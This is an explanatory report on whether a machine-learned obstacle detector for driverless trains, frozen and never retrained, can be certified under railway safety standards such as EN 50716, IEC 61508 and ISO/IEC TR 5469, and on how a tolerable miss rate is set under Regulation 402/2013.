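# Certifying machine-learned obstacle detection for trains when the model is trained once and never updated

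## What does a train's obstacle detector do, and what does freezing it mean?

An obstacle detector is the set of sensors and software that reports whether something is on or near the track ahead of a train. Most trains don't have one, because the driver watches the track. Operators who want to run driverless trains on ordinary lines need a detector, and the usual candidate for the software is a neural network, a program that learns its task from thousands of example images instead of following rules written by an engineer. Developers can freeze the model, which means they stop its learning before the train enters service. It is harder to establish whether the same model can then remain in use, unchanged, until the train is retired.

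### What the driver does

Railways describe automation by grade of automation (GoA), from 0 to 4. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) and *Safe.trAIn*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, give versions of this scale that differ only in detail.

| Grade | Who drives | Who watches the track |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | The driver, on sight | The driver |
| GoA 1 | The driver, while automatic train protection supervises | The driver |
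| GoA 2 | Software between stations; the driver gives the order to depart | The driver |
| GoA 3 | Software; an attendant on board works the doors and can take over | A machine, or nobody if the track is closed off |
| GoA 4 | Software; the train needs no staff on board | A machine, or nobody if the track is closed off |

The big step is from GoA 2 to GoA 3, where there is no longer a driver at the front watching the track. Higgins (2026), in *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains*, reports that the driver on that line authorises departure and the control system then runs the train to the next station. The driver can still intervene. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025), in *RailGoerl24*, a set of images of people staged on and near railway tracks, regard watching the danger zone as the most challenging of the driver's tasks to automate.

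Drivers also judge whether the people and objects they notice might become a danger. When a train enters a station, software could correctly label every one of the dozens of people it passes and still not identify which of them might step off the edge. *Beyond object identification* (2024), a study based on interviews with 33 train drivers, criticises AI research for concentrating on labelling and neglecting this kind of judgement.

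Kobe and Lille already had driverless trains in the 1980s (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF, the French railway safety authority, *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, 2024). By 2023 the world had 1,686 km of GoA 4 line, according to a study by the public transport association UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology* summarises.

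Most of those lines keep obstacles off the track, so their trains don't have to detect them. Tunnels and barriers close off the track, and UITP (2020) found that platform screen doors were the dominant protection at the platform edge. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, explain that the control system on such a railway can safely assume the track is clear. Tagiew and colleagues note that these metros, nicknamed "horizontal lifts", need no onboard cameras to look for people, and give Nuremberg's as an example. Nuremberg's driverless trains had run for over a decade without an accident when Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) reviewed them in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. That good record is very weak evidence about the safety of trains that must detect obstacles.

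An open line has level crossings, low platforms without doors, unfenced stretches and trees that fall in storms. Fencing all of it would not pay, according to Tagiew (2023) in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, and autonomous trains are attractive because they could use existing track as it is. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn have run a driverless Mireo train on an open German network, using on-board sensors to detect obstacles, but this was a test and not a commercial service, according to the Romanian news report *Trenul fără mecanic devine realitate! Test spectaculos în Germania*.

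### Why detection must reach hundreds of metres

When a branch has fallen in its path, a train can only sound its horn and brake, whereas a car can steer around it. A train's braking distance is also about five times that of a road vehicle, according to *OSDaR23* (2023), another railway image dataset.

A train with speed $v$ and constant deceleration $a$ stops in a distance $d = v^2/(2a)$. Tagiew assumes a speed of 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, and an immediate emergency deceleration of 1 m/s². The train then needs 36.1²/2, or about 652 m, to stop. Each second that the detector and brakes take to react adds 36 m. At 160 km/h and the same deceleration, the braking distance is 988 m. This is close to the upper end for trains in *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025), which gives 1,000 m, compared with 70 m for a typical car.

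Detecting an obstacle late is still much better than missing it. Suppose the detector first reports a stranded car at 300 m, the median distance at which human drivers spotted a passenger car by day in one set of measurements Tagiew collected. The train hits the car at $\sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}$, about 26.5 m/s or 96 km/h. That is a terrible collision, but the horn has given the people in the car between nine and ten seconds to get out. At night, the human median for the same car drops below 60 m, so a human driver often could not have stopped in time either. On a curve or in fog, no on-board sensor can detect obstacles along 652 m of track.

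### From camera to brake

Suppose a tree has fallen across the line, in daylight, and the train is 700 m away.

How much detail a camera captures of a distant obstacle depends on its lens. The camera that Tagiew and colleagues used is 1,920 pixels wide with a horizontal view of 85.7 degrees. Through an ideal lens with that view, a person 0.4 m across and 652 m away covers about 0.6 of a pixel, which gives a network almost no information. Long-range detection therefore needs a narrow telephoto view as well. *High-Precision Low-Cost Gimballing Platform for Long-Range Railway Obstacle Detection* (Hajj Assaf, von Einem and colleagues, 2022) proposes a steerable mount that points a telephoto camera and a laser at suspicious spots on the track.

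Other sensors fill some of the gaps. According to Hajj Assaf and colleagues, LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, typically reaches less than 300 m when it is dense enough to make out objects, while radar reaches beyond 1,000 m but at that range picks up only large, reflective things such as metal. Radar would therefore miss a tree at that distance. Ristić-Durrant, Franke and Michels (2021) point out in *A Review of Vision-Based On-Board Obstacle Detection and Distance Estimation in Railways* that ordinary cameras are no use in tunnels or at night, so designers tend to combine several sensors.

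The picture then goes through one or more neural networks, which work out where the track runs, what objects are in view, and how far away they are. *OSDaR23* lists these as the sub-tasks of any complete system. The German research project safe.trAIn, which built an example safety argument for a driverless regional train, used a separate network for the first of them. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes this network as taking a camera image and returning a mask, a second image that marks which pixels are track. The software needs all three answers because a tree is an obstacle only if it is across the rails. Tagiew warns that in a curve, a fairly small error in distance is enough to make an object beside the track appear to be on it, or the reverse.

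A network typically outputs a score rather than a yes or no, so engineers choose a threshold above which the detector reports an obstacle.

The decision may then pass through a voter, which is simple logic that compares two or more independent detection channels. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a design for slow freight trains, which exists only on paper, where one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. If either channel reports the tree, the voter reports an obstacle. If they disagree about the distance, it passes on the shorter one, and if they keep contradicting each other for long, it signals a fault. The train's control computer receives the result and applies the emergency brake. Gleirscher and colleagues expect that engineers can build and certify everything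 after the voter with ordinary railway methods, so only the perception part would be new.

### Training, misses and false alarms

A network's weights are the numbers inside it that determine its answers. They are set by a learning algorithm during training, not chosen by an engineer. The algorithm repeatedly shows the network an image and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network's answer differs from the correct one. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note on how the French authority might authorise such systems, explains why this matters for safety. A conventional program gives the right result if its rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed. A network can execute its arithmetic perfectly and still be wrong about a tree, because training produced bad weights or the training images contained too few trees.

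Developers therefore check a trained network on a test set, which contains images not used in training. Bätz and colleagues divide one of their collections into 1,500 images for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for testing. They split it by geography so that a network can't improve its test score by memorizing places, and they do not publish the correct labels for the test images.

A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the detector reports a clear track despite an obstacle, so the train continues at full speed. Gleirscher and colleagues make this the top-level hazard of their analysis. Misses should be judged over the whole approach rather than image by image. A detector that overlooks a fallen tree in one image may find it in the next, a fraction of a second later, when the train has travelled only a few metres further. But if it misses the tree because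 it has never learned what a fallen tree looks like from the front, more images of the same tree may not help.

A false alarm, or false positive, means that the detector reports an obstacle on a clear track. Tagiew notes that many mainline trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have come to a full stop, so one false alarm can damage the train and delay the trains behind it. False alarms also have far more chances to happen than missed obstacles, because the track is nearly always clear. A detector that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one in every 10,000 were a false alarm, and the train braked each time, it would make between three and four emergency stops an hour.

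Lowering the detector's threshold reduces missed obstacles but increases false alarms. If the threshold is so low that the detector always reports an obstacle, it will never miss one, but the train will never move. A high enough threshold eliminates all false alarms, but the detector then misses every obstacle.

Braking is not always safe. In an example from EPSF, the detector sorts what it sees into no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train brakes for anything solid, but it accelerates to the highest permitted speed for smoke, because a train that stops beside a fire may catch fire. Mistaking a human for a rock does no harm in this scheme, since the train brakes for both, but mistaking a rock for smoke could be disastrous. Overall accuracy, the figure developers like to publish, counts both mistakes equally, so it is a poor measure of safety by itself.

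### Frozen, and frozen for good

People who argue about "frozen" networks sometimes have different things in mind, and there are three arrangements to keep apart.

A network that learns in service keeps adjusting its weights based on what the sensors record on the line. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aviation, car and railway industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) call this online learning. They leave it out of their analysis because they think it is reasonable to start with systems whose training ends before they enter service. One reason to exclude it is that two trains of the same type could soon carry different networks, and the tests the developer ran before approval would not have covered either one.

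With frozen releases, the model's weights do not change while the train is running, but the operator replaces the whole model from time to time. Each release is a fixed version with its own weights, tests and approval.

A never-updated model is a frozen model that has only one release, for the whole life of the train.

EPSF's note firmly opposes learning in service, arguing that investigators must be able to replay an accident with the detector in the state it was in at the time. A year later, Boucault and colleagues list as an open question whether freezing is necessary and sufficient for that. Either way, an argument for freezing does not by itself justify never updating the model. A frozen release and a never-updated model behave identically on any given day and differ only over years, as new releases replace old ones.

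A train that enters service in 2030 and runs for 35 years will retire in 2065. If its model is never updated, its detector will still be recognising cars, bicycles and work clothes from pictures taken in the 2020s. EPSF considers a network's accuracy guaranteed only as long as its training data match what the sensors deliver, and it wants applicants to describe how they will keep checking this match.

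### Some safety vocabulary

The hazard rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. For an obstacle detector, it depends on how often the train meets an obstacle and on the miss probability, which is the chance that the detector misses that obstacle. If a train met one obstacle every 10,000 hours and the detector missed one obstacle in 100, the hazard rate would be one dangerous failure per million hours.

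A function's tolerable hazard rate is the highest hazard rate that is acceptable for it. A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade from 1 to 4. Each grade corresponds to a range of tolerable hazard rates, with 4 the most demanding. Gleirscher and colleagues assume SIL 3 for their freight trains.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In safe.trAIn, researchers at Fraunhofer IKS led the work on a safety case that uses a graphical notation to organize the evidence.

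The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the detector may be used, such as lines, speeds, light and weather. EPSF calls this the scope of use and wants a guarantee that the system never operates outside it. So if the ODD excludes thick fog, a person or a system has to detect the fog.

An independent assessor is a body outside the project that checks the developer's evidence. Fisher and colleagues explain that European railway authorities rely on notified and designated bodies to assess whether equipment conforms to the standards. EPSF also expects a third party to review a neural network's training and validation.

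Certifying a component is different from authorising a vehicle. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with the rules. The railway authority gives permission to run, and EPSF states that it will not authorise learned equipment on its own, only the entire vehicle, including the network. A detector can therefore be certifiable even if its train is not permitted to carry passengers. Anyone who later replaces the network is also modifying an authorised vehicle.

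## What do EN 50128, its successor and IEC 61508 say about learned components?

European railway developers must satisfy an assessor about both what their software does and how they made it. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, sets the rules, and for over a decade the best known was EN 50128:2011, written for signalling software. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), known as EN 50716, replaced both EN 50128 and the separate standard for software on board trains. Countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards, so a new obstacle detector falls under EN 50716. The railway standards build on IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry.

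Engineers can estimate how often brake valves wear out and fail, but software doesn't wear out. A wrong line of code is wrong on every train, every time the program reaches it, and CENELEC concedes that nobody knows how to prove a reasonably complex program free of such faults. EN 50716 therefore regulates how people develop software. It rates the techniques a developer might use at each of five levels, which rise from Basic Integrity through SIL 1 to SIL 4.

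### What "not recommended" obliges a developer to do

Item 13 in the list for software architecture is "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". CENELEC rates it "not recommended" (NR) from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at Basic Integrity.

NR (not recommended) is the lowest of five ratings, below mandatory, highly recommended, recommended and no recommendation. There is no rating for "forbidden". A developer who uses an NR technique must write down the rationale in the project's quality assurance plan, and an independent assessor decides whether that rationale is good enough.

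The rating removes some of the developer's protection against rejection by the assessor. CENELEC publishes approved combinations of techniques. At SIL 3, for example, a developer can combine defensive programming (code that checks its own inputs and results), error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces and a structured method with one of five further techniques. The assessor must accept that choice and may check only that the developer applied it correctly. The assessor may accept or reject any other set, including any that uses machine learning, since no approved combination includes it.

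Aiming for a lower SIL doesn't help, because the rating is the same at SIL 1 as at SIL 4. Only Basic Integrity is exempt, and that level is for functions whose effect on safety is below SIL 1. A camera that gives a human driver an extra prompt might qualify, depending on the risk analysis, but a detector that watches the track in place of the driver would not. Gleirscher and colleagues assume SIL 3 even for slow freight trains.

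EN 50128 had a much narrower entry in the same place, "Artificial Intelligence – Fault Correction", which covered programs that use AI to predict and repair faults in a running system. An obstacle detector doesn't do this, so a developer could argue that the old entry didn't apply to learned perception. That argument doesn't work under the new title. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, still has the narrow entry in its current edition, from 2010.

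| Standard | Entry | Below SIL 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50128:2011 | AI, fault correction | No recommendation | NR | NR |
| EN 50716:2023 | AI and machine learning | No recommendation | NR | NR |
| IEC 61508-3:2010 | AI, fault correction | No such level | No recommendation | NR |

The rating allows a learned component if the developer gives a rationale, which a competent team could write quickly. But to conform to EN 50716, the developer must still show that the software satisfies each requirement to the degree its integrity level demands, and several of those requirements fit a trained network very badly.

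### The four difficulties in Annex C.3

CENELEC explains its rating in Annex C.3. The annex is non-binding guidance, but an assessor judging a rationale for machine learning will probably start there.

The annex describes a machine-learning project as having three parts: training data, a model with undetermined parameters, and an algorithm that sets those parameters. The model and the algorithm are ordinary programs, so engineers can develop them to a given SIL in the usual way, along with the platform that runs the finished network on the train. That leaves the trained weights, for which CENELEC lists four challenges. It calls them hard, meaning that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those now under development.

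The first item on the list is completeness of the training data. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write rules that describe what a fallen tree looks like, so the examples have to serve as the specification. CENELEC asks for enough examples to make it "sufficiently unlikely" that the train will meet a situation missing from the data, but gives no figure for "sufficiently". Counting the trees in a data set does not show how many ways of falling are missing from it. The condition also covers actual practice, which for a never-updated model means several decades. The annex doesn't discuss this time span.

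Engineers also cannot interpret the trained network, because it consists of numbers and they cannot tell which ones relate to trees, for example. CENELEC concludes that testers cannot know how much of the network's behaviour their tests have covered. They also cannot use static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to make up for this.

Another problem is that the network may not have learned the right function. A network is useful because it generalises, so it can recognise a tree it has never seen. This also makes it hard to validate, because the validator has to judge its behaviour on inputs that nobody listed beforehand. If every training picture of a fallen tree dates from the morning after a storm, the network may have learned to report trees, or it may have learned to report wet ballast under a grey sky. It would score equally well either way on test pictures from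 the same mornings.

The last difficulty is that a tiny change to an image can completely change the network's output. CENELEC attributes this partly to missing causality, since a network learns correlations between pixels and labels but not what makes something a tree. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), an international technical report on AI in safety functions, describes an attack that disrupted a network's output using only stickers on physical objects. It adds that sensor noise or a hardware fault might have a similar effect without an attacker.

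All four difficulties exist from the day the train enters service. Freezing the weights solves none of them, but it does ensure that the train uses the same network the developer tested.

### Why code coverage shows nothing about a network

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Branch coverage, for example, records whether every "if" in the code has gone both ways. At SIL 3 and 4, one option CENELEC gives is to measure branch coverage together with compound-condition coverage, which examines the conditions within decisions that combine several of them. These measures are useful for ordinary programs because every rule an engineer wrote is somewhere in the code, so coverage shows which rules the tests never reached.

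Now take a toy detector that receives two numbers about the track ahead. One is $w$, the share of the track's width that something blocks, and the other is $c$, the contrast between that thing and the ground. Both run from 0 to 1. The network has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ w - 0.2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ c - 0.5)$$

It computes a score $s = \alpha h_1 + \beta h_2$ and reports an obstacle if $s$ is above 0.1. To keep things simple, training sets only the two weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

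The code makes three decisions: whether $w - 0.2$ is above zero, whether $c - 0.5$ is above zero, and whether $s$ is above 0.1. Two tests cover both outcomes of each. A pale trunk across most of the track ($w = 0.9$, $c = 0.9$) makes all three come out "yes", and an empty track ($w = 0$, $c = 0.1$) makes all three come out "no". Each decision has only one condition, so the two tests also achieve full compound-condition coverage. The table gives the score $s$ for three possible outcomes of training.

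| Weights | Pale trunk | Empty track | Dark trunk ($w=0.9$, $c=0.3$) | Dark branch ($w=0.5$, $c=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 0.7, obstacle | 0, clear | 0.7, obstacle | 0.3, obstacle |
| $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$ | 0.4, obstacle | 0, clear | 0, **miss** | 0, **miss** |
| $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0$ | 0.14, obstacle | 0, clear | 0.14, obstacle | 0.06, **miss** |

All three detectors run the same code, pass both tests and achieve 100% coverage. The detector with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$ has learned to rely on contrast, so a train using it would hit a dark, wet trunk at full speed.

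A stricter tester could ask for a test of every combination of active and inactive hidden units. Here there are four combinations, and the dark trunk produces one of them, so this tester would catch the detector that relies on contrast. The detector with $\alpha = 0.2$ would still pass, because it reports the dark trunk and fails only on the smaller branch. The method also doesn't scale, because a network with 1,000 such units has up to $2^{1000}$ combinations.

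TR 5469 describes the underlying difficulty. In ordinary software, the structure of the code roughly follows the structure of the problem, so testing one also tests the other. Most software that learns from data lacks this correspondence.

CENELEC does let developers use other coverage criteria if they can justify them. It already expects teams that build software from graphical models to define their own. For an obstacle detector, the natural choice would be coverage of the operational design domain, meaning how many combinations of light, weather, distance and object type the tests have sampled. This is a sensible measure, but the developer must first persuade the assessor that the list of combinations is the right one, which again raises the question of whether the data are complete.

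### Why traceability breaks

Traceability means that an assessor can follow each requirement to the design that fulfils it, then to the code, and then to the test that checks it. In the freight-train design by Gleirscher and colleagues, for example, the voter has to pass on the shorter of two distances when the channels disagree. An assessor can trace this requirement to a line of code that picks the smaller number and a test that feeds in two different ones.

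Whether the toy network meets the requirement "report a dark trunk that blocks most of the track" depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the thresholds together. The same numbers also determine how it responds to pale trunks and half-width branches. A real network has millions of weights, and no separate group of them handles dark trunks.

EN 50716 highly recommends traceability at SIL 1 and 2 and makes it mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. If a developer cannot adequately trace part of the implementation, the developer must demonstrate that the part has no bearing on safety. Nobody could demonstrate that for the weights of an obstacle detector, because they determine whether the train brakes. For prototypes and older software, developers may establish the traces after writing the code, as long as they do so before verification. This does not help with a network, because training does not make its weights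 traceable.

A developer could treat the whole network as one component, with one requirement and one set of tests. The assessor decides whether this tracing is "adequate", and I expect most would refuse it if the requirement were only "detect all obstacles". TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian on a road, where it is hard to define in advance everything that counts as a pedestrian, such as a person in a wheelchair. But the report also cites existing standards for sensors that detect people, which break the task into measurable requirements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a tolerance. An engineer can trace these requirements whatever technology the system uses.

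For trains, one requirement might cover detecting a tree trunk at least 20 cm thick, at up to 600 m, in daylight without fog, and have its own share of the training data and its own tests. This would restore the link from requirement to test, but not the link from requirement to implementation. The requirements would also not be independent of each other. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk also affects how the network handles the others. A few thousand extra pictures of trees in snow might make the network worse at detecting people in snow.

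### The draft amendment of April 2026

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) is a draft amendment to EN 50716 that the committee circulated for comment in April 2026, with a deadline of 26 June. Its foreword states that the amendment adds no new technical requirements, so it does not give learned components a softer rating. The scope note in EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), the Estonian standards body's page on the draft, gives the working group's reasons. Standards for verifying AI in safety-critical railway uses are still at an early stage, and the group found nothing mature enough to cite as grounds for less restrictive provisions.

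Most of the new guidance is about AI tools for software developers. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, which reproduces much of the draft, includes advice on tools that generate code, test cases or documents. Because suppliers change cloud-based tools without much notice, the committee suggests keeping local copies and recording which model version produced each output.

For learned components on the train, the draft keeps the NR rating and the four difficulties, with minor wording changes. It drops one sentence from 2023 claiming that industry was using AI components only where nobody required rigorous software verification.

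Voting in Serbia on the draft amendment closed on 5 June 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *Railway Applications* (ISS, 2025). iTeh Standards lists the amendment as unpublished and forecasts publication in late April 2027. Until it is published, the 2023 text applies unchanged.

### Could the weights count as application data?

Railway suppliers often get a program approved once and then configure it for each site. An interlocking, the system that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes, runs the same software at many stations, and each station has its own data on signals and points. Clause 8 of EN 50716 sets out the rules for such "application data". If a neural network's weights belonged in this category, a supplier could get the network's code approved once and load each new release of the weights as data.

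This reading has some merit. CENELEC explains that application data typically take the form of parameter values or descriptions of external objects, and weights are parameter values. The draft amendment also appears to support it, because in the passage that iTeh Standards reproduces, the committee writes that the list with the NR rating is "not directly applicable" to the production of application data.

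The reading fails because of a note in clause 8. When what the developer adds to the generic program determines how the system responds to its inputs, CENELEC treats the addition as application software, and the full software rules apply, including the NR rating. Weights determine that response. In the toy example, changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ turned a detector that stops for dark trunks into one that doesn't, without any change to the program.

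The rules for checking application data would not suit weights anyway. They are written for data that an engineer derives from a given installation, so that a colleague can check the list of signals against the signals at the station. At SIL 3 and 4, CENELEC approves two combinations of techniques. Both include functional tests and checklists, which are feasible for a network. But one also requires tabular specifications and formal design reviews, and the other requires a line-by-line inspection, in which no reviewer could notice that one of a million weights is wrong.

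Developers may verify the tool that produces the data instead of the data themselves, and the training program is such a tool. They then need evidence that the tool's output conforms to a specification, or that they would detect any output that didn't, but nobody can specify in advance what the weights should be. CENELEC also accepts comparing the outputs of two different tools, but this doesn't work either, since two training runs can produce equally good networks with completely different weights.

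In the draft amendment, the sentence just before the apparent loophole limits the list to "run-time functions", which include a detector that looks for trees while the train is moving. The apparent loophole more naturally means that engineers may use AI to help prepare ordinary data such as station layouts. TR 5469 supports this reading. It compares a model without its parameters to a software library, since the parameters contain most of the knowledge of the task.

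### The general standard is moving faster

IEC 61508 is due for a third edition. On 1 June 2026, the software part reached the stage before the final vote, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a page from the Albanian standards directorate (DPS). Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists 13 November as the close of voting on the second part, though this may be a planned date. The 61508 Association expects the whole edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

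According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the new edition of IEC 61508 will include AI in its scope and sort it into "software technology classes". For background, the drafts refer to TR 5469, which classifies AI in a safety system in two ways.

The technology class depends on how well existing methods can handle the component. Class I covers AI, such as a simple formula with hand-set parameters, that engineers can develop and review entirely with existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers AI for which no such methods are known. One product can span several classes. The libraries that do a neural network's multiplications can be Class I, while deep-learning models are more likely to be Class II or III.

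The usage level depends on what the AI does in the system. The railway examples below are only illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and automated decisions are possible | A detector that triggers the brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that checks whether the camera lens is dirty |
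| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | A tool that proposes test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network that spots leaning trees, so that crews can cut them down |
| D | Separated from the safety function, with no effect on it | Passenger counting |

Under TR 5469, a driverless train's obstacle detector is at level A1. For levels A1 to C, TR 5469 allows learning only offline, during development. Both frozen releases and a never-updated model meet this requirement.

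For Class II components, the report proposes that the developer look separately at how the team acquired the data, how it trained the model on them, and how the model produces its output. At each stage the developer chooses the properties the system should have, finds methods that address them, and sets criteria for accepting the results. Together, these steps support a single argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. The report gives no numbers for railways and, as a technical report, sets no requirements.

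Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to set requirements but is still in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. ISS lists the third part, which gives examples of application, as a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026.

TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508 depend on each other. According to a draft scope clause published by BSI, the British standards body, the new IEC 61508 will apply to Class I software, and to Class II software when combined with the additional requirements in TS 22440. The position of Class III is less clear, because the draft of the software part that BSI published also names that class, without the condition about TS 22440.

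If both documents appear more or less as drafted, a Class II network will have a recognised route through the general safety standard for the first time. This would not change the rating in EN 50716, but it would give a railway developer a solid source to cite in the rationale that an NR technique requires. That would help address CENELEC's 2023 complaint that no generally recognised good practice had yet emerged.

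Much depends on whether an obstacle detector is Class II or Class III, and the definitions make this hard to decide. A network is in Class II only if methods exist that achieve the necessary risk reduction. A developer who wants to use the Class II route has to show first that such methods exist, which for a SIL 3 detector is most of what the safety case was supposed to establish.

### Two readings of the same rules

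CLEARSY, a French company that develops safety-critical railway software, argues that a learned detector cannot meet these standards. This argument is hard to fault if EN 50716 is read literally. A trained network violates the standard's explicit traceability requirement. From SIL 1 upwards, every approved combination of component tests includes code coverage, which gives no information about how well a network detects obstacles. The committee also doubts that techniques now in development will be enough.

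In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022), Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte propose applying the railway standards to everything that engineers can build conventionally, such as the voter and the brake command. They would use other standards, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO 21448, only to evaluate the perception part.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to produce a safety case that covers a list of topics. It doesn't prescribe how to write software, so a trained network doesn't fail the standard merely because nobody can trace its weights. ISO 21448, from the car industry, deals with harm caused by the limits of a system's performance when nothing in it is broken, such as when a network overlooks a tree. The car industry has since added ISO/PAS 8800, and its preview from ISO (2024) includes a section on applying the main functional-safety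 standard for cars to AI systems. Work on it continues, and ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists a proposal for a new part on definitions and concepts.

Both sides accept that a learned detector cannot satisfy EN 50716 by itself. They disagree on whether an assessor and a railway authority may accept another kind of evidence for one part of the train. The text of EN 50716 gives some support to the view that they may, since CENELEC lets developers use unlisted techniques and different coverage criteria if they can justify them, and lets the assessor accept an unapproved set of techniques. But the standard does not exempt developers from traceability. I find this view more plausible as a prediction of what authorities will eventually do, and the opposing view more accurate about what the current text permits.

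Borrowing the other standards also has a legal drawback. iTeh Standards explains that when the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, products that follow the standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. An American standard and a car standard don't give a train this presumption, so the applicant would have to justify the perception part on its merits.

EN 50716 doesn't oblige anyone to change software that works, and CENELEC describes maintenance as something to do "if required". UL 4600 and ISO 21448 go further and call for the developer to keep collecting evidence from the field and to act if it contradicts the safety case. An operator could act without retraining the model, for example by lowering the speed limit or excluding a line from the operational design domain. But a developer who uses these two standards to get a learned detector approved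 can't treat the approval as finished when the train enters service.

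## How reliable must the detector be, and who decides?

No law or railway standard states how many obstacles a detector may miss. In Europe the applicant, usually the train's manufacturer or operator, proposes a target and defends it under Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, which sets a common method for assessing the risk of significant changes to the railway, such as removing the driver. An independent assessor checks the argument before the safety authority decides. The targets engineers have worked out appear to differ by a factor of thousands, partly because they measure different things.

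### Three ways to accept a risk

An applicant can show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. EPSF observes that applicants increasingly use the third method, because new technology often has no established rules and no predecessor.

A code of practice is a recognised set of rules that already controls the hazard. Fire detection has one, EN 45545, which lists where a train without trained staff needs fire alarms. Thomas and Conrad (2025) found no universal rules for learned perception in the railway or any other industry, as reported in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*. EN 50716 is the obvious candidate, but it rates machine learning "not recommended".

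ATO-RISK, a project funded by the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), did find codes for parts of the driver's job. Its members describe them in a paper in the proceedings edited by Oetting and Milius (2023), *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*. They would apply VDV 399, the German rules for driverless metros, to a train pulling into a platform, because it moves and brakes much like a metro. Those rules lead to SIL 1 and use a ball 30 cm across as the test object. The comparison with a metro does not hold for a train that passes the platform at speed. Even for an arriving train, VDV 399 only sets the target and does not help a developer show that a neural network meets it.

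The project's treatment of trespassers is more contentious. German law forbids unauthorised people to enter the track, and the project counts that law as a code of practice that covers the risk. Engineers therefore don't have to design the detector for trespassers or people attempting suicide, though the project still wants trains to detect them as well as possible. Engineers must still design it for children, people with dementia, track workers and anyone who has slipped down an embankment.

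Leaving trespassers out removes much of the harm from the calculation. *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022) reports that moving trains kill over 600 people a year on European railways, not counting suicides, and that another 250 to 300 die at level crossings. Most of these accidents involve level crossings or people crossing the track without permission. The network has to detect trespassers anyway, because no camera can tell whether an adult on the track is trespassing or has dementia. Excluding them therefore makes the target easier to meet on paper without changing the network's task.

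The second route, comparison with a similar system, has two candidates. One is the driverless metro, but it runs on protected track, so Thomas and Conrad conclude that only selected safety objectives carry over. The other is the human driver, whose performance is very hard to measure.

### The EU's design targets

According to EPSF, Regulation 402/2013 sets harmonised targets for electronic systems when risk is estimated explicitly. If the failure of a function could plausibly and directly cause a catastrophic accident, meaning one with multiple deaths, the applicant need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is down to $10^{-9}$ per hour. For a critical accident, which is less severe, the target is $10^{-7}$ per hour.

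A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would accumulate 500,000 hours a year. At the critical target, the fleet would have one dangerous failure in about 20 years, and at the catastrophic target, one in about 2,000 years.

Under point 2.5.11 of the regulation's first annex, a weaker target is also acceptable if the applicant shows that it maintains the existing level of safety in the country concerned. EPSF treats maintaining that level as the minimum, in line with the French principle of *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "overall at least equivalent". The clause is important for obstacle detection because the existing level of safety depends on human drivers, who often see an obstacle too late to stop. If an applicant can establish how well drivers do, the target of $10^{-7}$ per hour need not apply.

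### Obstacles met and obstacles missed

Targets per hour don't translate directly into a required miss probability. A detector that misses every obstacle causes no collisions on a line where there are never any obstacles. To a first approximation,

$$h = \lambda \times p$$

where $h$ is the hazard rate, $\lambda$ is the number of obstacles the train meets per hour, and $p$ is the miss probability. To meet a tolerable hazard rate $h_{max}$, the developer has to keep $p$ below $h_{max}/\lambda$.

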